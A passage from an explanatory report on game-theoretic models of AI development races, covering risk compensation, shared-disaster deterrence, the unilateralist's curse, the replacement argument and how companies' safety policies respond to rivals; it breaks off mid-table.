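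If the laggard catches up, it has an even chance of winning and so less reason to gamble. It can also deploy the level-1 version at the lower risk $\delta_1$. With $\ell=\tfrac12$, the condition for deploying becomes $e(1-\sigma)>2\delta_1$. Stafford and colleagues derive the same cut-off, below which both players wait until the technology is safe.

They conclude that a close race is safer than an uneven one when enmity is high and the laggard has a good enough chance of winning. If enmity or that chance is low, the laggard waits while behind and deploys once it catches up, so closing the gap adds risk. They prove this only for certain ranges of the risks and the speed of progress, but their calculations suggest it holds more widely, including with three players and when a disaster harms only the player that caused it.

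A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful. If a disaster caused by the laggard would harm both developers, the leader may deploy early to end the race before that happens. The next section covers models in which all players can choose to pause.

### How safer technology can raise the risk

*Risk compensation* happens when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. Stafford and colleagues show that in a race this can more than cancel the improvement. In their example, enmity is 0.3, one player starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and deploying the safer version carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the risk from full deployment is below about 17%, both players always deploy fully. Between 17% and 20%, the player behind holds off, and above 20% the leader does too.

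The last column of the table comes from solving Stafford and colleagues' model with their settings. Where the model has several equilibria, they consider the safest, so the column shows best cases.

| Disaster risk of full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Waits | Waits | Deploy the safer version | 4% |
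| 18% | Deploys the safer version | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% |
| 16% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 17% |
| 6% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 6% |

Reducing the risk of full deployment from 25% to 16% more than quadruples the total risk and leaves both players worse off by their own standards. The improvement brings full deployment within the risk they were already willing to take, and once one player deploys fully, the other has more reason to do the same. Below 17%, both players are already deploying fully, so every further improvement reduces the total risk. But even at 6%, the total risk is slightly higher than it was at 25%.

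Safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they reduce the risk substantially, or should make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

This advice depends on the model's assumptions that the winner gains only by not losing and that nobody benefits from the technology itself. Those assumptions may suit a weapon, but a medicine or a driverless car can save lives, so wider use after a safety improvement may be good even if it leads to more accidents. The sudden jumps in the table come from having only two players with identical preferences and three levels of knowledge. With more varied players, the change would probably be more gradual.

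### Developers that copy one another

Developers may copy what has worked for others instead of calculating their best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers that compete in pairs and tend to adopt whichever strategy earns more. The strategies are to be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safe and then copying the rival's last move. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but have a probability $p_r$ of losing everything.

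In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two safe developers split the prize, and two unsafe ones split it *s* times sooner but keep it only with probability $1-p_r$. Both do better by being safe if

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, being safe earns it half a prize or nothing, while being unsafe earns it a whole prize or half of one. Unsafe development therefore brings in three times as much before counting speed and risk, and safe behaviour spreads only if

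$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but unsafe development spreads, so Han and colleagues would regulate there. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group, and regulation would do harm. In very long races, they find cases where developers should take more risks than they do.

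These developers all start level, but some may have more rivals than others. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that unsafe development becomes much less common when a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Arranging the developers in a regular grid makes almost no difference.

### People playing the race

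Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game online. The 340 participants who completed it played in pairs as rival companies. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

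The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. From the second round on, participants still chose Unsafe an average of 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and found no difference. Participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their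 choices.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. The odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, after adjusting for the player's own last move and position in the race.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but they give no percentage. In their most detailed analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The comparison is hard to interpret because choosing Unsafe moves a player ahead,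 so the leaders include many people who were taking risks all along. The findings about position and the rival's last move come from analyses that the researchers added after their planned tests found no effect.

The rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. Only winners could suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe put a losing player at risk only if they went on to win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, a laggard that gambles may bring disaster on itself as well as on the leader.

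### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game as the human participants. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%.

Similar averages could come from different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of what it would do next. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, so it responded to risk much more strongly than people did.

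Pham and colleagues also tested position in races among three to five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano's rates barely differed, at 84% and 87%. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano that its company's executive liked taking risks, the pattern reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. They suspect this is because Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, as in the human game. In the models tested, changing the executive from very cautious to very risk-loving raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, far more than any effect of position.

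It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues report a full comprehension test only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Laboratory games like these can show how players respond to incentives the researchers control. In the human experiment, people behaved much the same at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%. But the researchers ran the risk levels on different dates and do not report assigning people to them at random, so differences between the groups could have hidden an effect. The experiment also can't show that competition made people reckless, because everyone had a rival. The survey experiment with structural biologists is better evidence on that point, because it varied whether a rival was likely.

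Firms and states also differ greatly from someone playing alone for a few pounds. They must consider their boards or ministries, regulators and reputations, and they can talk to their rivals. They don't know the exact risk, and their failures can harm people outside the race. The experiments therefore make it plausible that developers match a rival's risky move, but they don't show how often this would happen or how far a real developer would go.

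### Position and values

A developer's caution may depend on its position as much as on its values. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 accepts a 60% chance of disaster. The same leader would accept none with a lead of 0.5 and 90% with a lead of 0.05, although it weighs winning against disaster the same way in each case. Stafford and colleagues' two players also have identical preferences. When full deployment carries an 18% risk, the laggard looks more responsible because it waits, but it deploys fully as soon as it catches up.

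The leader's own enmity may not matter. Enmity enters the formula Δ/*e* through the second team's decision whether to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity, but the derivation also works if they differ. A leader that would be perfectly happy to see a rival succeed would still accept the 60% risk, because in that equilibrium the rival is ready to deploy with an 80% risk. The leader's values matter more if the leader can make a binding agreement or persuade its rival to hold back too.

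This is another reason why it is hard to judge developers by what they release. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview while OpenAI released its slightly weaker GPT-5.5 to the public. The two companies' values could explain the difference, but so could the fact that a company that is behind has more to gain from a wide release. A better test is whether a careful developer lowers its bar after a rival overtakes it, as it should if it was careful because it was comfortably ahead rather than because of its values.

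## Does the fear of a disaster that hits everyone hold the bars up?

Fear of a shared disaster keeps a developer's bar high only if the developer believes that holding back makes the disaster less likely. If it expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system immediately, holding back won't protect it, and the size of the disaster has no effect on its choice. If it thinks the rival might hold back too, fear of a big enough disaster can lead both to wait. Game theorists disagree about which of these situations the race to build AGI resembles.

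### Why a bigger disaster may not deter

In the two-developer model, a failure harmed only the developer that caused it, and the cautious developer never accepted a risk above its now-or-never cut-off of 10%. Suppose instead that a failure costs both developers *L*, and that the runner-up gets nothing even if all goes well. If the rival is about to deploy a system with the same failure probability, the developer compares

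$$\text{going first: } (1-p)v-pL \qquad\text{with}\qquad \text{coming second: } -pL.$$

The difference is $(1-p)v$, which is positive whenever *p* is below 100%. The cautious developer would now deploy at a risk of 50% or even 90%, however large *L* is.

Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In Tan's version, the system is worth *V* if it works, the runner-up gets a share *S* of that value, deploying costs *I*, and a disaster costs each player *D*. Going first is better than coming second if

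$$(1-2S)(1-p)V > I.$$

The disaster no longer appears in the condition for deploying, but it still affects whether deploying is worthwhile in itself, which requires $(1-S)(1-p)V > I+pD$. Where the first condition holds and the second fails, players deploy although they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this the *suicide region*.

Suppose the failure probability is 10%, deploying costs 1 and the winner takes everything. A player then prefers to go first if the system is worth more than 1.1. If a disaster costs each player 50, deploying has a positive expected payoff only if the system is worth more than 6.7, so the suicide region runs from 1.1 to 6.7. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the region extends to 57. A larger disaster makes deployment a worse bet without making anyone wait. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result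 with a different model, where firms race above a critical market size even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is a private liability that only the deploying player pays, so it doesn't cancel out. With two players the right amount is 2*D*, because a disaster harms both. In the example, a liability of 100 raises the value at which a player would deploy from 1.1 to 12.2, the point where deployment starts to benefit the two players jointly. Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay for a global catastrophe, so the player would post collateral in advance and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. This penalizes skipping certification, while the liability in the formula penalizes failure, so the collateral works only as well as the certificate predicts failure.

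The second remedy is to share the prize. In the example, giving the runner-up 45% of the value has the same effect as the liability. A larger disaster requires a larger share, but never more than half, because with an equal split nobody gains by going first.

### What happens if nobody deploys yet

The cancellation depends on what the developer expects to happen if it holds back. Let $p_1$ be the chance of a disaster if it deploys and $p_0$ the chance if it doesn't. Deploying then adds $(p_1-p_0)D$ to the developer's expected loss from a disaster, which is zero only if the two chances are equal.

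Suppose a system is worth 10 and carries a 10% risk of disaster today, which another year of testing would cut to 6%. If the developer holds back, its rival has a 50% chance of deploying at once. Otherwise both test for the year and are equally likely to win. Holding back therefore lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to 8%, counting a disaster caused by either developer. Leaving aside the costs of a disaster and of deploying, going first is worth 9 and holding back is worth 2.35. The developer gives up 6.65 to reduce the chance of disaster by two percentage points, so it waits only if a disaster would cost it more than about 330, whichever developer causes it.

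Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows the same thing. A state that refrains from a first strike survives, so the cost of war does raise the threshold for striking. Tan's model of AGI assumes that waiting makes the system safer, but it compares the leader and the follower only at the moment when one of them is about to deploy. Tan leaves the value of both waiting to future research.

Tan defends the conclusion by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to accelerate. The conclusion follows if that assumption about the rival is right, but a rival that also fears the disaster might behave differently.

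### When a large risk makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) allows for that possibility in a model of two countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either country accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c* from accidents, misuse or conflict.

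If the rival keeps to the baseline, a country that accelerates gains $(\tfrac12-x)(A-B)$ but loses *c*. If the rival accelerates, the country loses *c* whatever it does, so only the gain affects its choice. Tan's cancellation now applies only in this second case. The table shows one country's payoffs with $A=10$, $B=2$ and $x=0.25$, which make the gain from accelerating 2.

| What the countries do | Payoff if *c* = 1 | Payoff if *c* = 3 |
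|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| The rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 instead of 6. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. With a cost of 3, a country prefers the baseline if it expects its rival to choose it too. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both equilibria. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*, because the players must agree on the better equilibrium and trust each other to keep to it.

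A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates how likely disaster must be before a side prefers a mutual pause to building the system alone. If nobody builds it, nothing changes. If one side builds it alone, that side gets $(1-p)v-pL$, so it prefers a mutual pause once *p* exceeds $v/(v+L)$. This is the now-or-never cut-off for a developer with no rival. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the cut-off is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. How much a side would hate losing doesn't affect the cut-off, because a rival that has paused can't win. A developer with a 10% cut-off would therefore stop at that level of risk if it trusted its rival to pause, but would accept almost any risk if it was sure the rival would deploy.

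Abraham and colleagues assume that a second accelerating country adds no danger. If it did, restraint would have some value even against a rival that was already accelerating. In the example, an extra loss of more than 2 would make mutual acceleration unstable. The assumption fits a race in which the first system prevents any other from mattering, but it fits a market with several dangerous systems much less well.

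Restraint can also be easier to sustain when the game lasts many rounds. Abraham and colleagues model this with AGI arriving at random and each pace of development bringing some income in the meantime. In the example with a cost of 1, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable when the baseline pace earns just 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace has to earn 1 more. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race between the United States and China could create conditions for cooperation.

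### Racing ahead or keeping pace with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), which they can change at any time in response to each other. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a *hazard*, a chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

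A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's. In the *racing* strategy, both firms always go at full speed. In the *pacing* strategy, firms that are level at the threshold advance along it at speed *g*. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether and when to wait for it.

Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, discount the future at rate *r*, and face a constant hazard λ whenever they are above it. Profits grow at α − β if both race and at *g*(α − β) if both pace. For each unit of current annual profit, the two paths are worth

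$$\text{pacing}=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad \text{racing}=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}.$$

Both firms therefore do better by pacing if

$$\lambda>(1-g)(\alpha-\beta).$$

With $r=0.1$, $\alpha-\beta=0.04$ and $g=0.5$, profits grow by 4% a year if firms race and 2% if they pace. Pacing is worth 12.5. Racing is worth 16.7 with no hazard, 12.5 with a hazard of 2% a year, and 9.1 with a hazard of 5%. The cut-off is 2% because firms give up two percentage points of growth by pacing. At that hazard, racing firms would have an 18% chance of disaster within ten years.

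Fudenberg and Koh show that below this cut-off only racing is an equilibrium. Above a second cut-off, $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between the two cut-offs, both are equilibria. If α is 0.08 and β is 0.04, the second cut-off is 4%. A larger danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, although the cancellation effect alone would suggest the opposite.

The two cut-offs differ because holding back costs a leader more when its rival keeps racing. A leader that spends a year moving along the threshold instead of racing gives up half a unit of capability, which reduces its later profits by about 4%. If the rival also slows down, its lower capability offsets half of that loss, leaving a net loss of about 2%.

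This also explains why both firms can keep racing even when both would prefer to pace. Suppose the hazard is 3% and one firm expects the other to race whatever happens. If they are level, slowing down doesn't make the firm any safer, because the rival will cross the threshold anyway. If the firm is ahead, slowing down keeps it safe only until the rival catches up, and by then it has lost its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing immediately, and this difference is enough to keep both firms racing.

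A safety improvement can therefore help or harm, depending on its kind. If it cuts the hazard above the threshold from 3% to 1.5%, joint pacing is no longer stable, and firms that faced no risk may start racing and face a 1.5% risk each year. This resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model. But if faster safety research raises *g* from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cut-offs fall to 1% and 2%, and restraint becomes easier.

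Pacing also becomes less attractive if capability is already far above the threshold, because the hazard remains during a pause until safety catches up. By the same formulas, level firms facing a 3% hazard would pause if safety could catch up within about 2.6 years, and would otherwise keep racing. With a 10% hazard, they would wait for up to nine years.

Firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also counted the harm to everyone else, they would pace at lower hazards. But they can also see each other's progress, and Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can't.

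In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Executives whose firms were between the two cut-offs would have good reason to voice support, since they would be willing to slow down if the others did. But executives who only wanted their rivals to slow down would also have good reason to voice support.

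### How bad the disaster has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two states would pause developing superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, and *C* is how bad a catastrophe is on the same scale. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after pausing causes none. When the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build it, racing against a paused rival of equal ability raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

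By their formulas, two equal states both race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a coordination game. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the 1.6 cut-off falls to 0.8.

The pattern changes if one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. When *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Above 3.6, both pause without needing to trust each other, because the laggard knows that the leader will pause anyway.

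These values of *C* are low for a catastrophe that could include extinction, so the model makes a moratorium look quite achievable. But the model assumes that if both states pause, one of them still develops superintelligence safely and neither loses anything through the delay, which is closer to careful development than to a ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that states increasingly perceive the danger as large, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes since 2023. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government considers *C* high enough to give up a lead.

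*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that fear of a shared disaster slows companies down, but much less than it should. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the value of all three, and a company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

The fear is weak because each company counts only its own third of the harm but keeps all the benefit of its extra speed. If all three had to move together, they would accept another month of delay if it removed at least 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard (roughly the probability of catastrophe when risks are small). A company deciding alone accepts the month only if it removes at least 8.3 points. Impatience and ignoring the harm to the other two account for 0.75 of those points, and the chance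 to take the prize from them accounts for 7.5.

| What the companies face | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 75% |
| A prize that does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

If the companies still competed for the prize but each counted all the harm from its own research, the chance of catastrophe would be 33%, so neither the prize nor the uncounted harm explains the race by itself. If just one company adopted the common speed, the chance would fall only to 57%.

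The paper takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that companies spend half their computing power on capability research. The strength of the contest is therefore partly an assumption. If arriving early were half as decisive, the race would take 29 months and carry a 49% risk. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces the risk to about 4%, but the contest accounts for less of the difference. The 69-month rule would also nearly halt capability research, leaving it 0.06% of computing power. If the rule could add no more than a year, the risk would still be 47%.

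Safety spending alone reduces risk less in this model, because companies respond by going faster. If all three raised the safety share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common speed rule as well, it would fall to 4%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so the paper predicts that it will reduce risk without slowing the race. Open-source development would slow the race in the ideal case where every company published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard that its research added. But the model leaves out foreign rivals that could use the same findings.

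### When rivals disagree about the risk

In most of these models, rivals agree about how likely and how bad the disaster is. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the things they leave out, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Yet rivals who disagree about the disaster are the closest match to two developers with different bars. A developer that thinks a disaster is more likely, or that it would be worse, acts as if the expected loss were higher.

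The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' game suggest that restraint is stable only if the less worried country is worried enough, so making the cautious country more afraid does not help. If the cautious country puts the cost of acceleration at 3 and its rival puts it at 1, the rival accelerates whatever the cautious country does. Knowing this, the cautious country accelerates too, although by its own estimate it gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get from mutual restraint.

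Rivals may also disagree about who would win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement between two states that each see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without one. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth at most 1.5 and losing is worth nothing, breaking the agreement is rational only for a state that thinks it has more than a 74% chance of winning, since 1/(0.9 × 1.5) is 0.74. At most one state can actually have a chance that high, but two overconfident states could each believe they do.

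Suppose that in Fudenberg and Koh's model the cautious firm believes the hazard is 5% a year, its rival believes it is 1%, and the cut-offs are 2% and 4%. The rival then always races. If the cautious firm is ahead, it moves along the safety threshold only until the rival catches up, and then it races too.

Developers may instead disagree about whose system is safer. Tan shows that the cost of a disaster then affects the decision again, but now gives developers a reason to deploy sooner. If a developer thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10% chance, going first seems to reduce the risk by five percentage points. With a disaster cost of 50, that reduction is worth 2.5, more than the deployment cost of 1 in the earlier example. The developer would deploy even if its system had no other value, and a worse disaster would make it more eager. Tan calls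 this benefit the saviour premium, and cites AI company leaders who have justified joining the race by saying they need to keep less careful rivals from winning it.

Both developers can believe this about each other, but then at least one of them must be wrong. The argument also holds only if deploying first stops the rival from deploying at all. If the rival deploys later and the two risks are independent, the total chance of disaster is 14.5%, which is higher than if the rival had deployed alone.

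A very worried developer may still hold its bar. In the moratorium model with two equal states, suppose the rival sets *C* at 1 and therefore always races. A cautious state also races if it sets *C* at 5, but pauses if it sets *C* at 10. Pausing raises the rival's chance of winning from 50% to 82% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%.

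## Is there any point in holding back if a rival will deploy anyway?

Holding back usually prevents some harm even when a rival is likely to deploy, because the rival's system may come later, reach fewer people or never appear. It prevents the least harm when a single deployment by anyone is enough to cause all of it. In that case, the developer with the lowest reliability threshold decides for everyone, a problem that several AI companies acknowledge in their safety policies.

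### When one deployment is enough

If one company keeps its driverless cars off the road, it protects the people who would have been near them, whatever other companies do. But once one laboratory has published the recipe for a dangerous virus, the others can't undo the release by holding back. The EA Forum, a discussion site about effective charity, gives the examples of a single country using geoengineering to cool the climate and of the introduction of rabbits to Australia. If five developers have the same system and will accept failure probabilities of up to 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, the least strict will release it once its failure probability falls to 5%, and the four stricter limits make no difference.

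This can happen even if all the developers have the same bar, because they may judge the evidence differently. Suppose a system is not ready, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is. The chance that at least one of them deploys it is

$$1-0.9^5=41\%.$$

With ten developers it is 65%, although each is as careful as before.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. They show that even when all members of a group care only about the common good, the group acts more often than it should if each member acts on personal judgement. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because they valued the item more than everyone else did.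 Similarly, the first developer to deploy is often the one that most underestimated the risk.

The curse can therefore raise the risk at which an industry first deploys, even if no developer loosens its own threshold. Suppose five developers will each deploy once they estimate the risk to be 1.67% or lower, but their estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of two. The lowest of the five estimates will usually be less than half the true risk, so the first deployment typically comes when the true risk is about 3.6%. To bring that down to 1.67%, all five would have to set their thresholds at about 0.76%.

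### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. They consider three ways to follow it. Members of the group can discuss their evidence before anyone acts, each can correct their own judgement for the unilateralist's curse, or each can defer to the group even if they still disagree.

A vote is one way to defer to the group. In the table, each of the five developers is also assumed to have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a ready system.

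| Rule for deploying | Deploys a system that is not ready | Holds back a system that is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may deploy | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

With a majority vote, developers rarely deploy a system too early or hold back one that is ready. Giving every developer a veto prevents almost all premature deployments, but it holds back 41% of the systems that are ready, which is also harmful if those systems would save lives.

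A developer can also correct its judgement without a vote. Suppose a system is as likely to be ready as not before any tests. After a good test result, a developer should be 90% confident it is ready. If the developer then learns that an equally competent rival has tested the same system and held back, its confidence should fall to 50%. With two such rivals it should fall to 10%, and with four to about 0.1%.

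In practice, a rival's silence is weaker evidence than this, because the rival may not have finished its system or may be short of computing power. Developers would learn more by sharing their test results, but they have commercial reasons not to, and an agreement between them about when to release could break competition law. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

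The calculation also assumes that the developers' mistakes are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they all make the same mistake, and the chance of a premature deployment is 10% instead of 41%. A vote would not lower that 10%, because all five would vote the same way.

A broader objection is that people who acted alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many advances began with someone who ignored the majority. This is a good argument against applying the principle to every new idea, since society can drop a bad idea after trying it. The argument is weaker for a deployment that nobody can reverse.

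*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) raises a different doubt, that people may already conform more than their own reasoning would justify. If so, they may be correcting for the curse without knowing it, and a deliberate rule would make them too cautious. This may be true of a committee of colleagues but is less likely of rival companies. Companies earn more by going first, whereas the people in Bostrom and colleagues' model have no selfish reason to act.

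### Testing the replacement argument

The *replacement argument* is that a developer changes nothing by holding back, because a rival will deploy anyway. This is true only if the rival's system would arrive as soon, do as much harm and reach as many people as the developer's own.

Suppose a developer's system would cause 100 accidents a year for two years, after which a safer version would replace it. If the developer holds back, there is an 80% chance that a rival will launch instead, six months later and with half as many users. The rival's system causes 50% more accidents per user. The share of the original harm that the rival would replace is

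$$0.8\times\frac{1.5}{2}\times 0.5\times 1.5=45\%.$$

Launching would cause 200 accidents, and holding back would lead to an expected 90. Holding back therefore prevents an expected 110 accidents, even though a rival will probably launch a more dangerous system.

By the same formula, holding back does harm if the rival's system is dangerous enough. If that system caused four times as many accidents per user, holding back would lead to 240 accidents, 40 more than launching. A developer that is much safer than its rival can therefore have a good reason to deploy, but it has to show how much safer it is, how soon the rival would follow and how many customers would switch.

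This example favors the replacement argument because it assumes that the developer's launch keeps the rival out of the market. If the rival launches either way, the developer's system adds to the danger from the rival's system instead of replacing it. Two systems that each have a 3% chance of a serious failure have a 5.9% chance of at least one failure if they fail independently. If they share a flaw and always fail together, the chance stays at 3%, but both sets of users are harmed at once and neither system can stand in for the other. The second system adds no danger only if it would never fail alone and a failure of the first would already do all the possible damage.

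Delay can also be valuable even when the rival is certain to deploy. If a dangerous capability arrives six months later, others have that much longer to repair software or prepare a medical response. The benefit is smaller if nobody uses the time.

Finally, a cautious developer that slows down can make its rival somewhat more careful, whereas the argument treats the rival's decision as fixed. In the two-developer model, if second place is worth nothing, the less cautious rival accepts a 16.1% risk when it expects the other developer to deploy at a rate of 0.8 a year, and 12.5% when it expects a rate of 0.4. The rival still accepts much more risk than the cautious developer would.

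If five developers all use the replacement argument, each may be correct that the other four would deploy without it. Together they still cause a deployment that perhaps none of them wanted. Even if the argument is right that one developer can't prevent deployment alone, it doesn't rule out an effective agreement among all five.

### The argument in AI companies' policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. In the version of 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

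OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk matters most, because it requires OpenAI to test the replacement argument before relying on it. How strict it is depends largely on what counts as a meaningful increase in risk. If a rival's system has a 12.5% chance of causing a disaster, deploying a second system with an independent 3% chance raises the total to 15.1%. The condition about the rival's safeguards is weaker, since the required level falls whenever a rival with worse safeguards appears. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

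In May 2026, OpenAI still described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, most of which dated back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The new version may not include the clause.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones and Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small.

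Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite its most significant update yet. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as current on 2 December. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide measures are stricter, and Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

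Some promises now depend on what competitors do. The first two rows of the table apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
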